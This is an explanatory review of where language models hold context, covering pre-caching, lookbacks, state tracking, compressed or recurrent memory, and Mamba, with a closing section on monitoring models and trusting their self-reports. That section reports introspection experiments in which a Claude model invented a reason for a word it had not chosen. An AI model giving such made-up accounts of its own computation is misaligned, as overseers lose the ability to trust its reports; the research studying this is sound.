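A feature that doesn't help predict the next token isn't proof of pre-caching, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. When training strengthens a feature that is useful at one position, the model also computes it at others. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this circuit sharing. For a given position and layer, they split the training signal into a direct part from the next token, a pre-cached part from later tokens that read this position, and a shared part that doesn't pass through this position's vector.

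They applied this to a transformer trained on legal moves in the board game Othello. At any point in a game, the contents of some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. For these squares, the direct signal was indistinguishable from zero. Because the pre-cached and shared signals were both positive, linear probes could still recover the squares' contents, though less reliably than for squares that mattered. The shared signal was probably larger than the pre-cached one.

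On simple children's stories, tiny models had a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without. That gap is about six times the one in GPT-2, so its size depends heavily on the model and the text. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well in both kinds of model, which suggests that pre-caching isn't needed for simple syntax. Pre-caching contributed more to a feature indicating how far into the story a passage is.

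Myopic models also failed to learn a toy task that requires something like an induction head. A later head can match the note "previous: fox" at "jar" only if the note is already there. The early tokens in the toy task are random, so the note doesn't help the model predict the next token when it writes it. In ordinary text the previous token does help predict the next one, so an induction head could probably develop from breadcrumbs.

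Retraining a large model to trace these signals would cost too much, so for Gemma 2 2B Rofin and colleagues worked with the finished model. They removed one feature at position $i$ and measured the change $d_j$ in the prediction of each later token $x_j$, as a KL divergence. The ratio

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

is high if a feature mainly affects later tokens and low if it mainly affects the next one. They then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead from a single residual vector, and checked which feature directions these maps used. At every distance, the maps relied less on features with high $Q$ than on features with low $Q$. The upcoming words that an observer can read from a vector therefore come mostly from features that help with the next token anyway. Rofin and colleagues consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

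It is good evidence about one kind of preparation. Suppose the model labels a word so that later heads can find it. Removing the label would greatly affect later tokens, so its $Q$ would be high. But the label doesn't name any upcoming word, so a map trained to predict words wouldn't detect it. As Rofin and colleagues acknowledge, $Q$ also describes the trained model, not the history that produced it.

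### How far ahead a plan can reach

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, asked how much of the processing of a prompt concerns tokens beyond the next one. They trained small models on artificial tasks and used a compression network to reduce each model's activations over the prompt to a single code, and the top-layer vector at each generated token to its own code. Then they measured the mutual information between codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

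For sentences from an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth generated token. It didn't fall this way when the model read a list of connections between numbered points and wrote a route from start to goal. For routes with two intermediate stops, the prompt's code contained more information about the second stop than the first, as if the model had worked backward from the goal.

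Each of these puzzles had two correct routes and a decoy. On short routes, the prompt's code shared six to eight times as much information with the unchosen correct route as with the decoy. On long routes, the ratio was below two. The model may therefore work out several solutions before it writes one.

However, the study measures correlations, and the prompt includes the list of connections, so some of the information about later steps may be information from the prompt that the model has not yet combined. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use mutual information only for comparisons within a task, not as a direct measure of planning.

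In 2025, Anthropic researchers found causal evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had it complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and the model ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", the line ended in "green" and didn't rhyme.

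So the model had computed a rhyme several tokens before outputting it. The rhyme is of little use for predicting the token right after the line break, which is usually an ordinary opening word, so this looks more like pre-caching than breadcrumbs. It is less clear how common such plans are, since Nanda's poetry experiments on Qwen failed.

### Summaries at commas and labels

Researchers have also found conclusions at several other tokens that, like line breaks, have almost no content of their own. Tigges and others reported in 2023 that models judging a text's sentiment collect information about it at commas as well as at emotional words. Removing the sentiment direction at the commas alone made the models' classifications noticeably worse. Lean Wang and others found in the same year that, in prompts with labeled examples, the lower layers gather each example's content at its label, and the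 final position reads it from there in higher layers.

These tokens are convenient places for a summary because they come after the material they summarize. The causal mask prevents the word "terrible" from reflecting the rest of its clause, but the comma after the clause can reflect it. A summary at a comma may still be a breadcrumb, since the tone of one clause helps predict how the next one begins. This explanation is harder to apply to the dots in Brauer and colleagues' filler experiments, because the token after a dot is usually another dot.

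### Looking up a fact by its label

In other cases, the model leaves a fact at its original token and adds the information it needs to retrieve it later. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this in Llama-3-70B-Instruct using short stories about two people who can't see each other's actions. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is then asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

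They call the mechanism a lookback. The model copies a piece of identifying information to two places. One copy, the address, goes next to the stored fact and enters the key there. The other, the pointer, goes to the position that needs the fact and enters the query. Because the two copies come from the same source, query and key match, and attention fetches what is stored beside the address. In this story the model does this twice:

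1. It marks each person, each container and each drink as the first or second of its kind. These ordering labels are present at the names and containers in layers 20 to 34.
2. It copies the labels of Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", where they serve as an address. Beside them is the label of the drink itself, "second drink". All this is in place in layers 33 to 38.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to the last position of the prompt, where they serve as a pointer. They match the address at "coffee", and attention fetches "second drink".
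4. The last position holds this label until about layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56, the label serves as a pointer in turn, matches the second drink in the story, and fetches the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues found evidence for the last step by copying the residual vector at the last position from a donor story to a target story. In the donor story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the correct answer is "tea". The correct answer for the target story is "coffee". When they copied the vector above layer 56, the model answered "tea", as expected if the vector contained the finished answer. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The vector at those layers must have contained something like "first drink", which the model then looked up in the target story.

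To test the labels at the drinks, they used a donor with the same two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" with the donor's vectors at the same words. Only the order of the drinks differed, yet replacing the vectors around layers 33 to 38 switched the model's answer to the other drink.

A lookback can also make information seem to disappear. In some stories, a sentence says that one character can see the other, so the model has to answer with what that character saw instead of "unknown". Patching this sentence in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer, as did patching the question and answer positions after layer 31. Between those two ranges, neither patch worked alone, but patching both sets of positions together did. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the address and the pointer, since patching only one end replaces one without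 the other. A researcher who patched only one set of positions at a time would wrongly conclude that the information was absent from those layers.

Each experiment used 80 stories from a fixed template, all of which the model answered correctly. The researchers found the same mechanism in two other models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B, and on a second set of stories.

In the stories, information about the drink stays at its own token until late layers and then passes directly to the last position, unlike the status in Li's order prompts. In Li's prompts, the rule and the status together determine which conclusion will matter as soon as the model has read both, whereas only the question at the end of a story specifies the relevant person and container. This difference may be why a model stores a conclusion for Li's prompts and labels for the stories, but nobody has tested that with the same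 model and matched texts. The labels could well be pre-cached, since they do little to help predict what follows the word "coffee".

The two methods can also work together. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studies prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." It reports that the model binds the value in one place, while a separate mechanism at the query position selects between Anna's belief and reality. Some beliefs are stated and others must be inferred from what the character could see, so a stored value can itself be a conclusion.

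### Keeping track of a shuffle

When a text describes someone shuffling a row of cups, the obvious way to track their order is to remember it and update it after every move. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, tested whether transformers do this. They trained or fine-tuned models to read a series of rearrangements $a_0, a_1, \dots$ and output the resulting order $s_t$ at every position. With five or more objects, one can translate many other tracking problems into this one, including evaluating logical expressions.

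To update the order at each token, the model would compute $s_t = s_{t-1}a_t$. By the access rule, each move would need another layer, so a model with 32 layers could track the order for only about 32 moves.

One algorithm that the models learned avoids this by combining moves in groups. It works because rearrangements are associative, which means that $a_0a_1a_2a_3 = (a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$. In the first layer, each position combines its move with the one before it. In the second, it combines the result with the product from two positions back, in the third from four back, and so on:

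| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $a_0$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ |
| After layer 1 | $a_0$ | $a_0a_1$ | $a_1a_2$ | $a_2a_3$ |
| After layer 2 | $a_0$ | $a_0a_1$ | $a_0a_1a_2$ | $a_0a_1a_2a_3$ |

The number of moves covered doubles with each layer, so ten layers are enough for 1,024 moves. An intermediate entry such as $a_2a_3$ describes a net change to the order of the cups, not the order itself, so it would be the same whatever the order was before.

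The other algorithm first works out whether the moves amount to an even or an odd number of swaps in total. The sequence of the moves doesn't affect this, so the model can process them all at once, in a fixed number of layers. For five objects, knowing whether the total is even or odd rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders. The model then finds the correct order among the remaining 60 by combining moves in groups, as above.

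To identify the algorithms, Li and colleagues used probes and activation patching. With each layer, a probe would find the correct order at one more position if the model updated the order one token at a time, or at twice as many positions if it combined moves in groups. They found no evidence of step-by-step updating in any of the models, which differed in size, architecture and pretraining. Which of the two algorithms a model learned varied from one training run to the next, and the one with the shortcut seems to be less robust on long sequences.

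In both algorithms, the correct order appears at every position, but the next position doesn't build on it, so the model isn't updating a running state token by token. In the example above, position 4 would read $a_3$ from position 3, $a_1a_2$ from position 2 and $a_0$ from position 0. It would never use the finished order $a_0a_1a_2a_3$ at position 3. The partial products it needs come from different positions and layers, and all of them reach it through the cache.

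These models were trained on examples of the task and didn't write down intermediate steps. It is an open question whether a general-purpose model works the same way when it reads a story. A model that writes out the new order after each move does keep a running state, but it keeps it in the text.

### Separate vectors for storing and predicting

In a standard transformer, the residual vector at each position must both support a good prediction of the next token and supply keys and values for all later positions. The two sums in the training signal above therefore act on the same vector. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) suggest that these two functions compete, and they built a transformer that separates them.

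Their model processes an extra, learned token after every text token. The text token's keys and values stay in the cache permanently. The model makes its prediction at the extra token, whose keys and values remain available only for the next 64 text tokens, so the permanent cache is no larger than usual. The same weights process both kinds of token. Each training step takes up to twice as much computation as usual.

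They trained models with 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each. Compared with standard transformers, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose by 2.3 to 3.1 percentage points. Two control models tested whether this was due to the separation. One kept the extra token's keys and values permanently, which doubled the cache. The other, called Delayed State, also had the extra token but used it for both prediction and long-term storage, so it had the additional computation without the separation. These are the results for the largest size:

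| Design | Validation loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.458 | 63.2% |
| Double cache | 2.411 | 64.3% |
| Delayed State | 2.410 | 64.8% |
| Separate streams | 2.390 | 66.3% |

Monea and colleagues' figures suggest that separation plays a smaller role in the improvement than they conclude. They consider it the key, but Delayed State, which adds computation without separation, achieves 0.048 of the 0.068 reduction in loss, or about 70% of the gain at this size. Separation adds 1.5 points to Delayed State's accuracy at the largest size, but only about 0.1 points at 131 million parameters. The main results come from one training run per model, although a check with three runs at the 131-million size confirmed that the differences in loss were significant.

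Two further tests support the idea that the streams specialize. The text tokens received more of their training signal from later predictions than the vectors of a standard model did, and the extra tokens received less. When the researchers limited the permanent cache to the most recent 64 positions, the separated model's performance fell 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as Delayed State's, so its stored keys and values must contain more information that later predictions depend on.

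*Almost Free State Prediction Separation* (Langford, Godey and colleagues, 2026) took the design further with a prediction stream that stores no keys or values, so nothing that stream computes can reach a later position except through the token the program picks. At every position, the prediction stream starts from the same learned vector and gets all its information about the text from the other stream's keys and values. In a billion-parameter model, this lowered the loss from 2.896 to 2.867.

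However, a standard model trained on more text with the same number of arithmetic operations did slightly better, by 0.006. The separated design stayed ahead only when Langford and colleagues introduced it partway through training, where it led by 0.005 to 0.009. Most of the benefit appeared within about 15 billion tokens of the switch, so the keys and values of an ordinary model must already be close to what a separate prediction stream needs.

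In a standard model, the vector at each position is a compromise, but this appears to raise the loss only slightly. In Monea and colleagues' experiments, separation alone lowers the loss by about 0.02. GPT-2 improved by a similar amount in Wu and colleagues' experiment when it no longer had to prepare anything for later positions, although the two experiments measure different things.

The mixture is a bigger problem for anyone who decodes such a vector, because a feature found there may help predict the next token, a much later token, or neither, if the model computes it only because the same weights are useful elsewhere. A probe can't distinguish these cases. Rofin and colleagues removed features in Gemma and compared the effects on the next token and on later ones, which at least shows which predictions depend on a feature.

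## Does the answer change in models with windowed, compressed or recurrent memory?

The account so far assumes that the program running the model keeps the keys and values of every token at every layer. Many current models keep less, and some have layers that store no keys or values. In such models, the visible text may no longer determine the stored state, and there may be no attention pattern to inspect.

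### When the cache has a size limit

A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and carries all its information about the past in a state of fixed size. Oren and others argue in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (2024) that a transformer works the same way, except that its state, the key-value cache, grows by one row with every token. If a program limits the cache to $k$ rows, the transformer becomes a recurrent network with a bounded state. The program must then choose which row to drop whenever a new one arrives.

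Their rule, TOVA, drops the token with the lowest attention weight at the current step. An older rule, H2O, adds up the attention each token has received so far and keeps the tokens with the highest totals, along with the most recent ones. Both rules use attention to predict which entries the model will need, so they are a practical test of the attention account. Gould and van den Hengel (2026) point out in *Back from the Future* that a token accumulates attention for as long as it stays in the cache, so its total rises whether or not it is useful. They also point out that a fact mentioned only once may get almost no attention until a question depends on it, by which time the rule has dropped its entry.

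Gould and van den Hengel propose deleting the tokens that are easiest to predict from what follows. They score each token by

$$s_i = 1 - P(t_i \mid t_{i+1}, \dots, t_n)$$

To estimate this, they run the model over the tokens again with the causal mask reversed, so that each position attends only to later ones, and reuse the stored keys and values. A low score suggests that later entries already contain the token's information. But the score only measures whether those entries reveal which token was there, and the model may have stored more at that position than the token's identity. In Li's prompts about canceling an order, the conclusions were largely in the entries for punctuation and line breaks, which are often easy to predict, so this rule might delete those entries.

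Estimates of how much of the cache a model uses vary with the test. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* reports the perplexity of SmolLM2-135M, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is undecided between at each step. Perplexity rose from 26.5 with the full cache to 38.2 with only the last 128 tokens and 135.4 with only the last 32, so distant entries help. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PatchKV*, found more redundancy. They deleted 80% of a cache with KVzip, which keeps the entries a model attends to when repeating the text, and split the rest at random into two halves. Each half held a tenth of the original cache, and with either one the model still scored 55 to 58 out of 100 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages.

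Shrinking every cache entry can do more damage than deleting most of the entries. In KV-Direct's tests on SmolLM2, keeping only the strongest half of the components in the keys and values preserved over 95% of their energy (the sum of squared singular values), but the model reproduced only 15% of its original tokens.

### What survives a sliding window

Some models restrict attention to a sliding window of the most recent $W$ positions. Mistral 7B does this in every layer, and Muse Glimmer, an open model that Meta released in August 2026, does it in three layers out of four. A token outside the window can still influence the output, because later positions may have read it while it was inside, and still later ones can read those. By the access rule, each of these reads moves information up one layer. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) derives from this that a model whose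 $L$ layers all use a window can reach back at most $L(W-1)$ tokens. With 32 layers and a window of 512, that is 16,352 tokens. Information can travel further only if the model writes it out as text.

DeLise and Cromelin tested whether models use this route. They gave five models a prompt that began with a phrase like "The secret code is: ER", followed by filler and a request for the code. The program kept keys and values for only 512 positions. It deleted the oldest for each new one it added, but never recomputed those that remained. A model passed if it scored the right code above three other codes, so guessing would yield 25%. As a control, the same models processed only the last 512 tokens from scratch, and they averaged 24.4% once the code was just outside those tokens.

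The table shows accuracy with the rolling cache, by how many of the prompt's final tokens came too late to read the code's own entry. (The last column comes from a version with a longer introductory phrase.)

| Model | None | One | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 32% | near 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 47% | near 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 82% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 97% | 89% |
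| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 100% | 96% |

The middle column is weaker evidence than it looks. The closing question is about ten tokens long, so when only its last token came too late to attend to the code directly, the earlier ones could still do so and pass the code on. Nothing had to be stored in the filler. With nine tokens cut off, hardly any of the question had direct access to the code.

Another experiment avoids this problem. The prompt begins with a statement that the secret code is the value after a marker such as <Q3>. The marker and the code follow after 32 to 1,024 tokens of filler, and in the hardest trials they are followed by enough filler that the code's entry is gone before the question begins. When the filler before the marker was shorter than the window, Muse Glimmer chose correctly in 95.4% of these trials and Mistral in 54.2%. When it was at least 512 tokens long, the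 figures were 62.9% and 39.9%, and the other three models stayed close to chance.

In these trials the retained entries for filler words must carry the code, much as the entries for dots did in Brauer and colleagues' experiments. But the wrong codes don't appear in the prompt, so a model may be able to pick out the right one from a faint trace, even if it has lost the information that this code was the secret. Some failures may have a different cause. The program deletes the first tokens of the text, which often serve as attention sinks, and Xiao and others found in 2023 that deleting them can destabilize a model. The two most successful models both have sliding windows in their design, but the five models differ in too many other ways to conclude that this explains the results. DeLise and Cromelin didn't alter any retained entries, so their results don't show which ones hold the code.

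A rolling cache is therefore redundant only if the program has also kept the text whose entries it deleted, because it needs that text to rebuild the cache exactly. If it rebuilds from the 512 visible tokens alone, it gets a different state that lacks the code. An attention map at the last position would show weight on the question and the filler, with no sign of the code.

### Why recomputation failed on Gemma 3

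The KV-Direct paper reports that recomputing keys and values layer by layer, instead of reading them from the cache, failed on Gemma 3-4B, where 29 of the 34 layers use sliding windows. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday descriptions continue, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, the level expected from guessing. The other five models tested lost no accuracy. The paper attributes the drop to the windowed layers, which it says rotate each key according to its position in the window rather than in the whole text.

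This explanation doesn't fit how rotation works. Write $R_j$ for the rotation at position $j$. The score between a rotated query and a rotated key is

$$(q_i R_i)\cdot(k_j R_j) = q_i\, R_{i-j}\, k_j^{\top}$$

so it depends only on the distance between the two positions. Counting from the start of the window shifts both positions by the same amount and leaves the score unchanged. It could do harm only if the program counted one way for queries and another way for keys.

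The developers' measurements don't fit the explanation either. They found mismatched keys with a test text of 24 tokens, while Gemma 3's window is 1,024 tokens long. In a text that short, the window and the text start at the same place, so both ways of counting give the same number. They also mention that their method skips the window's mask, but that makes no difference until a text is longer than the window, and HellaSwag questions are only a few sentences long.

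Gemma was also one of the six models that wrote the same 30 tokens with and without a cache, so its architecture allows recomputation. The fault was most likely in the layer-by-layer code, for example in its settings for the rotation, but confirming that would require inspecting the code.

### Fewer numbers per token

Other designs keep an entry for every token but make it smaller. Most newer models let several query heads share one set of keys and values. With $n_{kv}$ such sets in each layer, the program stores $2 \times L \times n_{kv} \times d_h$ numbers per token. The dimensions that *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* lists give these counts:

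| Model | Query heads | Key-value heads | Numbers stored per token | Without sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14 | 2 | 6,144 | 43,008 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12 | 2 | 14,336 | 86,016 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16 | 8 | 57,344 | 114,688 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 8 | 4 | 69,632 | 139,264 |

Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model, stores one short vector per token at each layer and computes the keys and values of all heads from it when needed. A layer with 128 heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers, would ordinarily store $2 \times 128 \times 128 = 32{,}768$ numbers per token. A latent vector of 512 numbers is 64 times smaller, although the model needs a few more numbers to encode word order. The reported reduction depends on the model chosen for comparison. The KV-Direct paper cites 93.3% for DeepSeek-V2.

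All three accounts still apply to these models, because each token has an entry and each head has an attention pattern. But less of each residual vector can reach later positions. In the example, the limit at that layer is 512 independent directions, however wide the vector is. Interventions are also less precise, because an edit to a shared key affects every head in its group, and an edit to a latent vector changes keys and values together. To separate a head's attention pattern from the information it retrieves, a researcher has to patch the keys or the values after the model has computed them from the latent vector.

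### A matrix in place of the cache

Linear attention does away with separate entries. Without the softmax, a head's output is a plain sum of values, each multiplied by the match between query and key, and the order of multiplication can change:

$$\sum_{j\le i} (q_i\cdot k_j)\, v_j \;=\; q_i \Big(\sum_{j \le i} k_j^{\top} v_j\Big) \;=\; q_i\, S_i$$

The matrix $S_i$ has a fixed size and contains everything the head uses from earlier tokens. For each new token, the model adds $k_i^{\top} v_i$ to the matrix. As *HydraHead* (2026) notes, this plain version has no way to remove old associations, so they interfere with each other over a long text.

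DeltaNet layers, which *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) sets out step by step, correct the matrix instead. They look up what it already returns for the new key and write only a fraction $\beta_i$ of the difference:

$$S_i = S_{i-1} + \beta_i\, k_i^{\top}\big(v_i - k_i S_{i-1}\big)$$

Gated DeltaNet also shrinks the old matrix a little at each step, so that old content fades.

Suppose keys have two numbers and values have one, with $\beta = 1$ and no fading. The model stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0), and then 7 under the same key. A query for that key now returns 12 with plain linear attention and 7 with the delta rule. If the delta-rule model next stores the value 1 under the key (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with the first, the two numbers in its memory change from 7 and 0 to 5.08 and −2.56, and a query for (1, 0) returns 5.08. No part of this memory belongs to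 one token, because every later token can change the same numbers.

Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet in three out of four layers, so a 32-layer version has 24 of these recurrent layers and 8 full-attention layers with an ordinary cache. *Beyond K/V Caches* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies three kinds of stored state in these models. The full-attention layers store keys and values. Each recurrent layer stores 128 × 128 matrices and a short history with four slots, from which a convolution (a weighted sum over neighboring positions) computes the next queries, keys and values. By the definition of a sufficient state, all three together take the place of an ordinary transformer's cache.

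In the 4B and 9B versions, each recurrent layer has 32 matrices, which hold 524,288 numbers in total. The 24 recurrent layers together hold 12.6 million, about as many as Gemma 3-4B stores for 180 tokens. A hybrid can also have no memory that grows with the text. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) describes one that combines recurrent layers with sliding windows. Its state has a fixed number of bits, so it must lose information if the text is long enough.

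Cai and colleagues set the short history in Qwen3.5-9B to zero, let the model process four tokens, and then restored either the history or the matrices to their values from an undisturbed run. Four tokens later, the output's KL divergence from normal was 0.070 when they had restored the history and 0.007 when they had restored the matrices. The zeros had already dropped out of the history, but their effect remained in the matrices.

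They also converted the 4B model's state for use in the 27B model. One adjustment brought the converted matrices much closer to the 27B model's own, cutting the relative error from 1.01 to 0.28, but the output got slightly worse, with its KL divergence rising from 0.65 to 0.69.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that removing the recurrent layers from Qwen3.5 multiplies perplexity by more than 35,000, while removing the full-attention layers multiplies it by 82. This is poor evidence about where the model stores information from earlier tokens, because the recurrent layers outnumber the full-attention layers three to one and removing them disrupts far more than memory.

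Researchers also can't use some familiar tools on Gated DeltaNet layers. *TokenGate* (2026) explains that these layers have no attention weights, and that a program can't delete a single token from the matrix. To leave tokens out, it has to rebuild the matrix from an empty state using only the other tokens. Anyone who exchanges caches at chosen positions in such a hybrid, as Loos and Eberle did with Qwen3.5, has to decide how to handle the matrices, which have no positions.

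### Tracing names through Mamba

State-space models such as Mamba also carry a fixed-size state from token to token. At each step they scale down the old content and add new input, by amounts that depend on the current token. As in a transformer, each Mamba layer adds its output to a residual stream, so activation patching works in much the same way.

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies indirect object identification in a Mamba model with 48 layers and 370 million parameters. The task resembles the one given to GPT-2, which used sentences about Mary and John. In one prompt, three friends called Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office in the first sentence, and the second sentence stops after "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The model should name Lucas. It answers about 96% of such prompts correctly.

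Mamba has no attention weights to block, so one study used a substitute for attention knockout. It replaced the input to a layer's convolution with the input from a prompt that had a different name. Because the convolution feeds the state, this stops the relevant information from moving between positions through either one. The study did this in all layers, then restored them one at a time, always choosing the layer that improved accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 39 and 15 were among the restored layers every time.

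In layer 39, the convolution moves each name one position forward before it enters the state. To test whether they could edit the name there, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged the state's input for each name over 50 to 100 prompts. When they subtracted the average for one name and added the average for another, the model ranked the intended answer higher in more than 95% of cases. The averages were interchangeable among the three name positions in the first sentence, but much less so between a name's first mention and its repetition.

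In GPT-2, attention heads near the top fetch the name from its own position once the model reaches the end of the prompt. In Mamba, the state of layer 39 carries the names along to the last position, and the layer's writes to the residual stream matter for the answer only at that position. Removing all the layer's connections from other positions lowered the accuracy of the circuit found in the study only from 85.2% to 83.8%. The study covers one task in a small model, with prompts from four templates, and doesn't establish what happens before layer 39. But it cites other studies in which linear probes, steering vectors and a trained version of the logit lens also worked on Mamba, and one that extracted implicit attention matrices from it.

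### Context held as a change to the weights

In all these designs, the weights stay the same whatever the model reads. Lee and colleagues changed them to make up for missing cache entries. Their method, PatchKV, compresses the cache of a passage and then calculates a correction $\Delta W$ to the output matrix of each MLP. Let $h_i$ be the MLP's inner activations at a token and $z_i$ the rest of the layer's output, both with the full cache, and let $h'_i$ and $z'_i$ be the same quantities with the compressed cache. The correction should satisfy

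$$h'_i\,(W_{out} + \Delta W) + z'_i \;\approx\; h_i\, W_{out} + z_i$$

for many tokens at once. Ridge regression, a least-squares fit that penalizes large corrections, gives the solution directly, without gradient training. The tokens come from texts in which the model repeats the passage or follows general instructions, such as listing its key facts. The later questions play no part in the fit.

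With no cache, the patched model reached up to 73% of its full-cache accuracy on SQuAD. Without the patch, accuracy was close to zero, so knowledge from training can't explain the result. However, SQuAD's passages are short. The patch also doesn't save space for a short passage, because it contains as many numbers as the matrices it changes.

Lee and colleagues also made a patch for each of the two half-caches that had scored 55 and 58. The halves scored 85 and 88 with their own patches, but only 66 and 67 with each other's. A patch therefore supplies some information about the passage that helps either half, but much of its benefit comes from filling the gaps in the particular cache it was made for.

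This makes it hard to argue that the context has a single location. The version without a cache has no entries for the passage that an attention pattern could include. The answer enters the residual stream when the patched MLPs process the question, much as a fact learned in training would. The definition of a sufficient state treated the weights as given and the same for every text, but here they vary with the text, so they are part of the state. The same passage can be held as text, cache entries, a change to the weights or a mixture, depending on the program that runs the model. Ordinary inference programs don't change the weights, so this doesn't affect where an unmodified model holds its context.

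### Splitting the residual stream

Monea and colleagues gave storage and prediction separate streams. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, instead divide the residual stream according to which part of the model writes to it:

$$x_i = x_i^{\text{token}} + x_i^{\text{context}}$$

Attention heads write only to the token stream, and MLPs write only to the context stream. The model computes queries, keys and MLP inputs from the sum of the two streams, but it computes values from the token stream alone. In a stricter version, the token stream keeps the original embeddings at every layer.

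The values in the strict version contain only token identities. The letter-counting transformer described earlier couldn't work the same way here, because its colon token attended to a letter but received a count. At every layer, the text and the attention pattern together show what a head moves. The model can still use computed results to choose where to attend, since queries and keys are computed from both streams.

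The strict version had a loss of 2.66, compared with 2.58 for a model with a single stream. In the version where both streams change, setting the token stream to zero raised the loss by 36%, and setting the context stream to zero raised it by 9.5%. Replacing the token stream with random embeddings raised the loss by 28%, less than setting it to zero did, although Kerce and Fox describe it as worse. The models have at most 29 million parameters and were trained on school materials, so it is unknown how much the strict version would raise the loss of a large model.

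The designs differ in which methods still work:

| Design | Probes and logit lens | Attention patterns | Exchanging stored quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | Work as before | Show only positions inside the window | Works for retained entries, which may contain information from deleted ones |
| Shared or latent keys and values | Work as before | Work as before | Affects several heads, or keys and values together |
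| Linear attention and state-space layers | Work on the residual stream | No softmax pattern, only indirect substitutes | Works for whole states, or for what one position writes into them |
| Weight patch | Apply where the model reads the question | Omit deleted parts of the passage | Works for whole patches, as Lee and colleagues showed |
| Split stream | Apply to each stream separately | More informative, especially in the strict version | Applies to each stream separately |

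Two of these rows apply at once in a hybrid such as Qwen3.5. A position may get no attention weight in any of the eight full-attention layers and still influence the output through the matrices of the other 24 layers.

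## What follows for monitoring a model and for trusting its reports about itself?

Attention maps can miss part of what influences an output, so it would help to be able to ask the model what it has computed. Its report is useful only if information about the earlier computation reaches the position where the model writes the report. The report must also depend on that information, because a model can write a plausible account of its thinking without using it.

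### What the architecture permits

The writer known as janus argued in 2025 that nothing in a transformer rules out such reports. The argument is that keys and values carry earlier results forward along a vast number of routes. Suppose a piece of information has to travel $m$ positions to the right and $n$ layers up. It can move to the right in any of $n+1$ layers of attention, so the number of possible routes is

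$$\binom{m+n}{n}$$

Information that moves forward two positions and up one layer can take three routes, with both forward moves in the lower layer, both in the upper layer, or one in each. For 100 positions and 30 layers, there are about $10^{29}$ routes. janus concluded that language models can, in principle, introspect on what they computed at earlier tokens.

That conclusion is right, but the number of routes adds little to it. A single route is enough to carry a result forward, and all $10^{29}$ routes still end in vectors of fixed width. The access rule also applies, so if a state forms in a layer near the top, later positions have few layers left to turn it into words.

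Experiments are needed to find out whether models actually use these routes to report on themselves. The experimenter has to know what state the model was in, and the text must not reveal that state.

### Injected thoughts and planted intentions

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) created such states in Claude models by concept injection. He recorded the residual vector that a model computes when asked about a word such as "bread", and subtracted the average vector for other words. He then told the model that he might inject thoughts into it, added the resulting vector to its residual stream at one layer, and asked whether it noticed anything.

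Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words.

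The injection continued while the model was answering, so this experiment doesn't show that the model read anything from its cache. In another experiment that does show this, Lindsey asked the model which word came to mind when it read a certain sentence, but replaced its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. If he added the "bread" vector at positions before the word, Opus 4.1 more often claimed that it had meant to say "bread". Adding the vector to the follow-up question instead had no similar effect, so the answer depends on keys and values cached at positions before the word.

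Lindsey suggests, but didn't test, that something like the concordance heads in the banana example could do this by comparing the word with an earlier prediction stored in the keys.

The experiment also shows that a report can draw on a real internal state and still mislead. The "bread" vector was present, but the model hadn't chosen the word, and it invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

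### A concept that only the cache can carry

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, designed an experiment in which the cache is the only possible route. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They added a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a first user message and a fixed reply.
2. They kept the resulting keys and values and removed the vector.
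3. They let the model process a second message, which asked whether it detected an injected thought in the previous one, and began its answer with "The answer is".
4. They measured the probability of "yes" as the next word.

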